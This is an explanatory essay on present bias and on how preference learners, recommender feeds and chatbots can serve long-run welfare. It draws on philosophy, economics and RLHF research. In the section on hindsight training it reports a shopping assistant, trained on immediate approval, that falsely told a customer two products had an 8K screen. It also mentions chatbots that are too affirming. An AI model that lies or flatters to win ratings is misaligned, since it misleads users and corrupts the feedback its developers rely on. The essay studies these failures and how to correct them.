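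A better reply is that the choice repeats, so the day-1 self also gains from a rule that covers both days. This is a strong reason to adopt the rule but a weaker reason to enforce it on day 2, when the benefit of the first task is already secure and the person faces a single task that they value at −0.4. Enforcing it then requires another reason, such as fairness to the self who kept the rule on day 1, or the authority of the plan itself, which philosophers dispute.

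### What each criterion requires a learner to know

Following the self who acts requires the least information, since the choice on the day reveals that self's ranking. The long-run criterion requires separate estimates of the effort and the benefit, which choices on the day can't provide.

The Pareto criterion requires those estimates too, but a rough estimate of β can be enough, because only the sign of each self's total matters. With an effort of 6 and a benefit of 8, every self gains from doing the task on two successive days if β is above 0.6. For 30 successive days, the threshold falls to about 0.09. A learner that can't measure someone's present bias precisely may therefore be able to justify helping with a daily habit, even though it can't justify insisting on any one day's task.

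| Criterion | One task | Both tasks or neither | What the learner has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run self | Do it (+2) | Both (+4) | Effort and benefit separately, and δ |
| Earliest self | Do it (+1.4) | Both (+2.8) | What the person would commit to in advance, and which date counts as the start |
| Self who acts | Skip it (−0.4) | Neither, deciding day by day | The choice on the day |
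| Pareto | No ranking | Both | Whether each self gains, including how it regards the past |
| Unambiguous choice, all evidence | No ranking | No ranking | What the person would choose under every possible arrangement of the decision |
| Unambiguous choice, binding plans only | No ranking | Both | What the person would commit to on each date |
| Weighted sum of the day-0 and day-1 selves | Do it if the day-0 self's weight is above 22% | Both, whatever the weights | Each self's gain or loss in a common unit, and the weights |
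| Best worst case for the day-0 and day-1 selves | Depends on the starting situation | Both | Each self's level of welfare, and which weights are plausible |

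## Arguments over the authority of plans and of present desires

Each welfare criterion gives some selves authority over others, and choices alone can't show which self should have it. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) begins with a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg, and the ship's blacksmith is about to seal the wound with a hot iron. Ahab begs the crew to stop, but they hold him down, and he later shows no resentment. Most people side with the crew. Schelling asks how we decide "which side we are on" in such conflicts, and Read's *Which side are you on?* (2006) takes its title from that question.

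### The case for the plan

People often make plans calmly and break them in a state that distorts their judgement. Schelling lists drowsiness, elation, infatuation and panic among these states. If someone freezing to death in the woods feels drowsy and asks to be left alone, we shouldn't obey. But people may also be calm because they aren't facing what the plan would put them through. Schelling says that in Ahab's place he would want the hot iron, but admits that this is easy to say when nobody is about to burn him. People also don't make every commitment calmly. *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation* (Cowen, 1991) cites a study of wartime radio appeals in which some listeners phoned at once to buy bonds so that they would be committed before they had second thoughts.

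Plans also tend to give equal weight to each of a person's days. In the running task, the day-0 self weights the effort and the benefit equally, but only because both lie in its future. It would give extra weight to anything that happened on day 0.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether reason requires people to care equally about every part of their own lives, as the self-interest theory holds. Under the rival present-aim theory, people should do whatever best achieves the aims they have now. Under the self-interest theory, people may favour themselves over others, so reasons can depend on who is acting. Parfit argued that it is then hard to explain why reasons can't also depend on when the person is acting. In his preferred version of the present-aim theory, some aims are irrational, so not every craving justifies acting on it.

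Parfit also thought that people could reasonably care less about a distant future in which little of their present character, memories and intentions will remain. This is a poor defence of present bias, because people change very little overnight and much more over ten years, yet someone with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 discounts both tomorrow and a day ten years away by 30 per cent.

Another argument for following the plan is that the person endorses it on reflection. This shows that the plan is the person's own, but not that it is good for them. Cowen describes how Immanuel Kant timed his meals, work and walks to the minute, and told his servant to get him up at five even if he pleaded for more sleep. Kant was proud of this routine, but his biographer saw it as a "painful anxiety" that left no room for spontaneity. Cowen suggests that people can concentrate so hard on what a rule will achieve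 that they overlook what they lose by following it.

Finally, later selves usually approve of the plan, as Ahab did. But Schelling points out that if you hurt one person to save another's life, the thanks of the person you saved would not prove you right. He then imagines learning that his other leg needs the same treatment, and wonders whether fear of a second burning would make him take back his thanks. Approval means more when the person has to go through the hardship again, as the Indian data-entry workers did each time they set themselves another target.

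### The case for the present self

The present self has to make the effort or give up the pleasure. That is a good reason to consult it, but not to always follow its preferences, because the future self may suffer more from the choice and can't yet object.

The present self also knows things the planner didn't, such as how tired the person is and who else is at the table. But temptation can affect what people believe. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that people who give in often change their minds about what is best, as Ginet explains in a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. A dieter may sincerely believe that one slice of cake won't matter, but only because it is in front of them.

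Plans made in advance can also be too strict. Cowen sees no general reason to want the rule-making side of a person to win. Someone who never gives in may become rigid, and occasional cheating may keep a dieter from abandoning the diet altogether. He also describes a person who stopped scratching their face by keeping their hands busy, and then developed a facial tic. Cowen says he relies on argument and anecdote, and he accepts that people who abuse alcohol or hard drugs may need the rule-making side to win.

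Some people make plans to indulge themselves more. *Self-Control for the Righteous* (Kivetz and Simonson, 2002) discusses consumers who find it hard to choose luxuries over necessities and may commit in advance to a luxury such as a cruise. A preference learner therefore can't assume that the long-run self always prefers the frugal or healthy option.

### How a resolution can outweigh a desire

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman asks how it can be rational to keep to a plan when one would now prefer not to. His example is a person who likes wine but wants to work after dinner, and so has a policy of drinking only one glass. When someone offers a second, the person values having it, just this once, more than refusing.

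Bratman gives two arguments for refusing. The first is that a general policy organises a person's thinking and conduct over time, while the wish for a second glass concerns only this moment, so the policy has a better claim to represent where the person stands. The second is based on regret. Plans are useful only if people don't keep reconsidering them, so there is a presumption in favour of following them. A clear present preference would normally override that presumption, since following a plan merely because it is a plan would be "policy worship". But the present preference loses some of its authority if the person knows they would regret drinking the second glass and would be glad to have refused it.

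In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton defines a resolution as an intention meant to hold firm against desires the person expects to have. Weakness of will is unreasonably giving up a resolution because of those desires. Someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and refuses to drink when desperately thirsty is being stubborn, not strong-willed.

Holton has to explain how a resolution can create a reason to act. Suppose a healthy young smoker would benefit from quitting soon, but this morning's cigarette will do her little harm. She should refuse it if she resolved to quit today, but may as well smoke it if she resolved to quit next week. Yet people can't normally give themselves a reason to do something just by intending to do it. Holton answers that a resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question. Once she reopens it, the resolution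 is only one consideration among many.

*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that an intention not to abandon a plan is as open to temptation as the plan itself. Hinchman (2017) asks, more basically, why the self who acts shouldn't determine what is rational at that moment. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) answers by treating a change of mind as a disagreement with one's own past judgement, an approach that doesn't require the person to avoid thinking. On this view, a smoker who now thinks one more cigarette would be fine should take seriously that they thought otherwise last week.

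Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), recommends taking a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Like any weighted sum of the selves' interests, this average requires a common unit, and Schelling doubts that there is one. He finds it as hard to weigh his own hour of agony against his later life as to weigh one person's pain against another's survival.

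Bratman and Holton ask whether a person may rationally keep to their own plan, which is a separate question from whether someone else may hold them to it.

### A dieter at a wedding

Suppose a dieter has resolved not to eat cake. An ordinary slice brings 6 units of pleasure today and 8 units of harm tomorrow, so the rule makes sense. At a close friend's wedding, sharing the cake brings 9 units of pleasure, so eating it is worth 9 − 8 = +1 from the long-run standpoint. With a β of 0.7, the self who made the rule would have valued eating the cake at 0.7 × 1 = +0.7 the day before, if it had thought of the wedding. That self and the self at the wedding both favor eating the cake, so the rule was too broad.

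An observer can't easily verify this. Even a dieter who would enjoy the wedding cake no more than any other cake wants it when it arrives, because 6 − 5.6 = +0.4, and may claim that tonight is special. Bratman's test is whether they would regret eating the cake more than refusing it. The occasion also matters for what Ainslie calls personal rules. Weddings are rare, so an exception for one sets little precedent, unless the dieter is attending one every Saturday this summer.

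One slice also does little harm, so an assistant that knows only the rule has no good reason to interfere. If the dieter had asked beforehand for help at this particular wedding, the earlier self would have taken the occasion into account, and the case for a reminder would be much stronger.

### A request to refuse a later request

Suppose that last month a person asked an assistant not to put money into their betting account, even if they later told it to, and tonight they tell it to. Unlike the dieter's rule, last month's request was meant for exactly this situation.

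Schelling thinks that when a friend has asked for this kind of help, we usually feel obliged to the self who obtained our promise, because we will have to explain ourselves to that self tomorrow. But he notes that American law doesn't let a weight-loss resort hold a guest who asks to leave, even if the guest signed up to be held.

Parfit described a harder case. A young Russian nobleman, who will inherit large estates, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever loses his ideals and asks for it. Years later, he asks for her consent. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

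The bettor's case for being released is weaker if tonight's request comes from a craving, because the selves before and after tonight would then want the assistant to refuse. The nobleman's later selves, by contrast, share his new values, so an average like Pettigrew's would increasingly favour releasing him as the years passed. Refusing is also much milder than locking someone up, because the bettor can still transfer the money without the assistant's help.

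### Temptation, new information and changed values

The bettor might ask for the same thing because of a craving, a new fact or a lasting change in what they care about.

| Cause | What has changed | Does the person want the rule to continue next month? | Would the earlier self accept tonight's request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | The reward is close | Yes | No |
| New information | What the person knows | It depends on the information | Yes, if it knew the same facts |
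| Settled change of values | What the person cares about | No | Perhaps not, even with the same facts |

Schelling's example of new information is a smoker who has agreed to pay a penalty for smoking, then learns that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke. Holton agrees that it is not weakness of will to give up a resolution because its premise was false, but only if the desire to give in didn't produce the new belief. An assistant can sometimes check the fact for itself, which is safer than judging how sincere the person sounds.

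Ginet suggests another way to distinguish these cases. People who make an ordinary resolution expect that a later change of mind would be a mistake by their current values and beliefs. A change of mind caused by the bettor's craving fits this description, but one caused by the smoker's diagnosis does not, because the earlier self would have accepted the diagnosis as a good reason.

A settled change in preference should last after the temptation passes and apply to distant dates as well as tonight. But the assistant may have helped cause even a settled change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems help shape the preferences they are meant to serve. If an assistant placed bets for a person every night for a year, it would have partly caused the person's new attachment to betting, so that attachment would be poor evidence that the assistant had been right to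 place the bets.

### Obey, ask, delay or enforce

An assistant that always obeys the latest request doesn't have to judge whether a person's earlier plan or present desire should prevail. But it can't keep a promise to refuse a later request, so it can't help people who want to be held to their plans. It also isn't neutral, because it always favours the more recent request.

The answer to "Do you still want to keep to your plan?" comes from the self whose judgement is in dispute, even though asking seems more respectful. If Holton is right, the question can also do harm, because it reopens the matter that the resolution was meant to close. Asking about a possible new fact or emergency is more useful than asking about the plan in general. Schelling proposes something similar for people who sign a contract to be confined until they have stopped smoking for thirty days. If they scream to be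 let out, someone should check what they are screaming about, and keep them in if they only want a cigarette.

A delay can help to separate a craving from a change of values. Suppose a bet brings 6 units of pleasure at once and 8 units of loss a day later. A bettor with a β of 0.7 would bet tonight, but would decline if the assistant would transfer the money only tomorrow, because the bet is then worth 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4. Someone who now gets 9 units of pleasure from betting because their values have changed would still accept, at 0.7 × (9 − 8) = +0.7. The delay must be long enough, though. With the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), the original bet is still worth 6/2 − 8/3, or about +0.3, when delayed until tomorrow, and the bettor would decline only if the delay were longer than two days.

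Delay also favours one side, whichever wish lasts longer. When the opportunity won't come again, delay is the same as refusal, as it is for a dieter who wants a slice of cake at a wedding.

Enforcing the plan can be criticized as paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The bettor is an adult who understands the request and is spending their own money. They may have been too strict last month, or may have written the instruction under pressure. Schelling worries that employers, judges and spouses could demand such "voluntary" restrictions once they became available.

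The usual reply is that the person consented, and that freedom includes being able to bind oneself. Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, argues that weighing one self against another can't answer the charge, because autonomy belongs to whole persons, not selves. He instead asks whether reasonable people who recognise their own failings could agree to a rule that will sometimes go against their preferences. Parfit's reply was that seriously harming one's future self for a small gain is morally wrong, much like harming someone else, so the person can't claim that it is nobody else's business.

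Consent is a better defence for an assistant than Parfit's reply, which could justify interfering with people who never asked for help. But the bettor consented last month and objects tonight, and last month's consent is not enough to justify refusing forever. It is easier to defend a rule that the person can cancel at any time with a few days' notice, with exceptions for emergencies. Someone whose values have changed can then end the rule permanently, while someone with a craving has to wait. The assistant should explain the notice period when the person sets the rule and not add one later.

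This defence doesn't cover a learner that only infers from someone's behaviour that they would want to be stopped. Such a learner can offer the person a rule of this kind but shouldn't impose one.

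## Recommender systems that optimise engagement

Few people tell a social media feed what they want in the long run, so the companies that run feeds mostly infer it from engagement, meaning measures of use such as clicks, watch time or session length. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of response, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

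*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that is designed only to make users happy but can measure only how long they stay. Such a platform can still end up giving users nothing of value. Critics often blame advertising revenue for results like this, but it plays no part in the model.

### A well-meaning platform

In the model, a user looks at items one after another, and two systems share control, as in the economic dual-self models. While interested, the reflective system gets an average value of v from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. The time spent on an item could have gone to another activity worth W. The impulsive system reacts only to the current item. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", the item pulls the user on to the next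 one before the reflective system can consider leaving.

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective system loses interest, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these items brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the user would like to leave but stays for as long as the items keep pulling. The expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p), and each one costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives

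utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective system anticipates all this, so the user opens the app only if the utility is at least zero. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Average session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 0 | 0.8 | 5 items | 10 |
| Strong pull | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| Strongest pull the user accepts | 10/11 | 0.8 | 15 items | 0 |
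| No pull, longer-lasting interest | 0 | 13/14 | 14 items | 28 |

A strong pull and longer-lasting interest both produce an average session of 14 items, but the user's utility is 1 in the first case and 28 in the second. A platform that tracks only average session length can't distinguish the two cases.

Suppose the platform keeps testing feeds with a higher p. Average sessions lengthen from 5 items to 15, which looks like steady improvement, but then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

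Some pull can benefit the user if it comes with better content. Suppose v = 3 + 0.8p. The user's utility then peaks at 11 when p is 0.5 and sessions last 6 items. A platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.93, where sessions last almost 19 items and utility is again zero.

Engagement can also mislead when content has no pull. If a platform replaces one good tutorial with a long series of mediocre ones, v might fall to 1.5 while q rises to 0.9. Sessions double from 5 items to 10, but utility halves from 10 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide when no content has much pull and all of it has similar value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, unlike a bowl of potato chips.

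The model counts only the reflective system's gains as the user's welfare. This resembles the long-run criterion and is open to the same objection, because the session data don't show that the impulsive system's enjoyment is irrelevant to welfare.

It also assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth. Suppose p is 0.95 but a user believes it is 0.8. They expect a utility of 10 − 4 = 6 and get 10 − 19 = −9. If they never correct the mistake, they keep coming back, and the platform never sees the sudden drop in use that would have revealed the problem.

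### What the user would do instead

Session length doesn't show which items a person chose or what they gave up. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) give each option two values for each user, enrichment (what the user really gets from it) and temptation (its immediate appeal). The user picks the option with the highest choice score, a weighted average of the two. The options are the recommended items and whatever outside activity is available at the time.

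Here is an example in which enrichment has a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 10 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Popular science programme | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7.00 |
| Outside activity: online gambling | 0 | 8 | 6.00 |
| Outside activity: exam revision | 12 | 1 | 3.75 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the lecture is useless because they will ignore it. The science programme keeps them from gambling and gives them 6 units of enrichment. If they would otherwise revise for an exam, the science programme does harm, so the platform should recommend the lecture, which the user will ignore in order to revise. Adding an option can also do harm, since showing the cat videos next to the science programme cuts enrichment from 6 to 1 for the user who would otherwise gamble.

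Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, at each step, the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user does something else. To estimate enrichment and temptation, they combine people's choices with their ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing it. The method also requires an estimate of how enriching people's outside activities are on average, which the platform could get from short surveys.

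In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this method produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone. It also did best in a simulation based on MovieLens film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which recommendations people accepted, so the researchers simulated those choices, estimated each film's temptation with their own model and treated the estimates as the true values. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't show whether people behave that way.

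### Teaching the algorithm

Users can also try to change what a feed offers them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a user's reflective system decides whether to accept a recommendation, and their impulsive system determines how long they stay. The algorithm maximises engagement and learns about a user's tastes from what they accept.

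Suppose a tempting item is worth 8 to someone and a less tempting one is worth 10, but most other users prefer the tempting kind, so the algorithm recommends it by default. If the person always accepts, they get 8 each time. If they refuse once, they get nothing that time, but the algorithm learns what they like and they get 10 each time afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, refusing is better if

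10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above 0.8. The person's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must therefore be longer than five recommendations. If the tempting item were worth 9.5, it would have to be longer than 20. Someone with a shorter horizon accepts everything, and the algorithm never learns that they would prefer something else.

A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes this easier. If tempting items keep the person engaged twice as long as the others, and the effort of clicking is set at 0.5, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.25. The person can click the button and still watch half of the tempting items, so they don't have to give up as much to show what they want.

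Shirali assumes exponential discounting, and present bias adds another obstacle. Suppose the same person has a β of 0.7 and a δ close to 1. Refusing now gives them nothing now and 10 next time, which they value at 7. Accepting now and refusing next time gives them 8 now and nothing next time. They therefore prefer to start refusing next time, and if they are naive, they keep putting it off.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in an online experiment that participants changed their behaviour when they believed this would get them better recommendations. Even older participants did so, though one might expect them to be less aware of algorithms. Such behaviour makes clicks harder to interpret, because someone may skip a video they would enjoy in order to keep similar ones out of their feed.

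### Films that people rent but don't watch

Anwar and colleagues mention that one of them rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it four months later, unwatched. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman looked for this pattern in 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of the Australian company Quickflix over four months in 2006. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted, had three at home at a time and paid no late fees. The researchers asked volunteers to rate 500 films on how much each was a "should" film, with long-term value, or a "want" film, with short-term appeal, then used the ratings to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue.

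Customers kept "should" films longer. The researchers estimated that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about 17 per cent (a day and a half) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers also sometimes returned two films in the reverse of the order in which they had rented them. This happened 13.3 per cent of the time when the film rented first was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3 per cent of the time when it was less of one.

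Only the gap of two percentage points is evidence of present bias, because moods and other circumstances can change the order in which customers watch films in either direction. The effect is probably larger than the gap, since some customers had watched the first film before the second arrived. Even so, a recommender that treated every reversal as a lapse of self-control would usually be wrong.

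People may also keep a documentary because they are waiting for the right mood. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because the difference in holding time shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that customers were correcting a mistake. But customers could also have become better at predicting their moods. In a separate survey of 121 people who had rented DVDs, 64.5 per cent said they had watched the "want" film first because it was more appealing at the time, and 31.4 per cent said they were saving the other for when they were in the mood.

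### Unwanted phone use

The strongest evidence that people use feeds more than they would like comes from an experiment by Allcott and colleagues that let people set limits on their own apps. In a 2026 brief for the Hamilton Project, they report that 89 per cent of people offered the limits used them, and that social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

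The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during those weeks, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. This is evidence of habit formation, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave out of their model. A feed that keeps people longer today may also make them want to use it more next month.

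Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent, so a single correction for everyone would suit few of them. The researchers estimate the resulting loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is compatible with people getting a lot of value from social media overall.

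These figures come from volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2020, before short videos became so widespread. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, and the effect would probably have been smaller without that help.

### Asking people which posts they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter users engaged with to what they said they wanted. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

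Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the most recent tweets (0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its choices of political tweets lower (0.18 standard deviations). Those political tweets also expressed much more anger than the most recent ones (0.75 standard deviations). Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a platform that looked only at usage would have concluded that users preferred the algorithm.

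The researchers also re-ranked about 20 tweets for each user by what the user said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side.

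The results therefore don't establish that people's considered wishes are less divisive than their clicks. The study also covered only one moment for each user. Its pool had only 20 tweets, half of them picked by the algorithm, which limited how much a different selection could improve on the algorithm's.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a pre-registered experiment with 6,488 people. It compared recommendations tailored to what people actually preferred with recommendations tailored to what they ideally wanted to prefer. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them were more likely to feel better off and to say that their time was well spent. This is the most direct evidence that a recommender can trade some engagement for satisfaction,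 although people's good impression of the recommendations doesn't show that they would keep choosing them over more tempting ones for months.

### Remedies and their limits

Surveys can show whether long sessions are good for users. In the model feed with a p of 0.9, average utility is about 3.7 for sessions of 9 items and about −5.7 for sessions of 30. In a feed with no pull, every extra item adds 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that as sessions get longer, utility eventually falls if p is greater than q and eventually rises if q is greater. Because platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where engagement is a good guide to utility and where it isn't.

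Survey answers have their own biases. People may rate a tempting video highly straight after watching it, and those who have already quit don't answer. A platform could instead ask people how long they meant to stay and compare this with how long they did. In the model, the average gap is p/(1 − p), so the platform can calculate p from it. But minimising the gap would be a mistake, because it is zero for anyone who never opens the app, and because in the example where better content came with more pull, the user was best off with one unwanted item per session.

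Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, can fall while the average session gets longer, so session length alone can hide a loss of users. Suppose people differ in W, the value of their other activities. With v = 3, q = 0.8 and no pull, anyone with a W below 3 uses the feed. With p = 0.9, everyone with a W above about 1.07 leaves, and those who remain have longer sessions, of 14 items.

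Replacing session length with retention works only if people leave when a feed stops being worth their time. They may stay because they underestimate its pull, have formed a habit, or have friends who stay. The Hamilton Project brief cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues on this social trap, in which people use a platform to avoid missing out even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. A company that switched to retention could therefore end up rewarding habit and social pressure.

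User controls let people state their wishes, but few people use the ones already on their phones, partly because they are hard to find. Most built-in limits can also be overridden immediately. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, some versions of the time-limit app made people wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit. If the temptation passes quickly, even a short wait lets people decide more calmly while leaving them free to continue. A limit that nobody can override may block people who have a good reason to continue, and they may stop using it. Controls help naive users least, because they see no need for them, and participants in the experiment consistently underestimated their future use.

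Breaks give the reflective system a chance to act. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with little pull and little value that does almost nothing to satisfy the user's interest. Suppose one item in five is a break, with p and v at zero and q close to 1. In the feed with v = 3, q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, the averages become v = 2.4, q = 0.84 and p = 0.72. Sessions shorten from 14 items to about 9, including breaks, and utility rises from 1 to about 6.2. In the feed with no pull, these breaks lower utility from 10 to 8.75 because they interrupt people who wanted to be there. Breaks may also lose their effect once people get used to them, as smartwatch prompts did within two weeks.

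The number of recommendations shown matters too. If each of five thumbnails independently has a 20 per cent chance of tempting someone, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will. More thumbnails also give the reflective system better options, so the right number depends on the content. A platform that chose the number by testing engagement would often show too many.

### Law on addictive design

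A law against addictive design has to distinguish features people come to regret from features they enjoy. The Hamilton Project brief proposes a test based on advance choice. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds increase use, so usage records can't be used to tell them apart. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the distinction to inform legislation and lawsuits.

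By June 2026, courts and governments had begun to act without waiting for that research. *K.G.M. v. Meta* was the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial. In March 2026, according to the Hamilton Project brief, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. The European Commission had preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the EU's Digital Services Act. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing under-18s algorithmically curated feeds without parental consent. The same year, Australia banned under-16s from major platforms. The New York law targets the ranking itself and still lets teenagers keep in touch with friends, whereas the Australian ban also takes away whatever benefits they get from social media.

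## Language models trained on immediate approval

Chatbot developers, like companies that run feeds, can easily measure what pleases people now, but it is much harder to measure what people are glad of later. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, a person compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these picks, and the developers train the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. The person usually picks straight away, before anyone has acted on the reply.

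### Two faults in a quick judgement

A quick judgement can go wrong because the judge doesn't know how things will turn out or gives too much weight to present comfort. Suppose that on day 1 someone asks a chatbot about the running task, which takes 6 units of effort that day and brings a benefit of 8 on day 2. One possible reply encourages them to do it, the other tells them not to bother, and they will follow whichever they get.

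| Value of doing the task, as judged | Thinks the benefit is 5, no present bias | Knows the benefit is 8, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| On day 1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| On day 1, after learning the true benefit | +2 | −0.4 |
| On day 0, without new information | −1 | +1.4 |

On day 1, both people prefer the reply that excuses them. The first person changes their mind when given accurate information. Only the second is present-biased, since accurate information doesn't change their preference and they would have wanted encouragement if asked the day before.

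Hired raters are probably more prone to the first fault, because they judge replies to other people and won't have to do the task. Kölle and Wenner found almost no present bias when people scheduled someone else's work. Users who rate their own conversations are more prone to the second fault.

### Moving the judgement later

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first fault. In ordinary RLHF, the judge has to predict the consequences of a reply, and the reply can influence that prediction, so a chatbot can raise its score by making people too optimistic. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model first simulates what the user would do and what would happen next, and the judge sees this outcome before choosing. The simulation may be wrong, but if it doesn't draw on the chatbot's claims, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them.

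The main test was a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products when the customer could not. A customer scored −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable one. Another language model played the customers during training. When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one case, this assistant falsely told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one. The version trained with hindsight said that none did.

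Liang and colleagues then tried both versions on 200 people.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer hindsight training. But the experiment doesn't test present bias, because the shoppers had a fixed requirement and nothing tempted them to ignore it. The paper also defines utility with exponential discounting, so the people in its theory are time-consistent.

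Judging in hindsight could introduce its own bias, since a later self that ignores past effort would approve of almost any sacrifice made for its benefit. The judge would need to see both the effort and the result, and give each full weight.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose collecting people's real judgements later instead of simulating outcomes. Their browser extension asks people to rate a chatbot's reply straight after a conversation. When they later open an email that seems related, the extension shows them the conversation again and asks whether they would change their rating. In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Ratings of trust fell 32 times and rose 8 times.

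This is weak evidence that people generally become less trusting. Trust was the only one of five qualities to change significantly (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would have a more than one-in-five chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The interviews are more informative. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another found that a recipe made less food than expected. Both had learned new facts, whereas a participant who noticed that the chatbot was too affirming, and decided to take its praise less seriously, came closer to correcting for comfort.

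To detect present bias, the extension would also have to ask people in advance what they prefer. A student could say at the start of term whether they want hints or full answers when they get stuck. Suppose they ask for hints, rate full answers higher whenever they are stuck, and later wish they had got hints. Present bias is then a plausible explanation, provided they knew all along how each kind of help affects learning.

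### Alignment myopia

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on short-term approval can harm people over months and years. They call this narrow focus "alignment myopia". Their review covers thinking skills, relationships, emotional wellbeing, and identity and agency. In each area they describe an immediate benefit that ratings capture well and a slower harm that ratings miss. For example, a chatbot that finishes a student's work feels helpful but may leave the student less able to do it alone. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, argues that usage-based pricing and retention targets also push companies towards short-term approval.

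The evidence for long-term harm is uneven. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. A year is long enough to matter, but the study concerns reliance on a tool at work, which could erode skills regardless of how developers trained the tool. Several broader claims, such as the weakening of collective memory, rest on researchers' warnings rather than measured effects. But some research finds that AI companions can reduce loneliness, particularly for people who already have some social contact.

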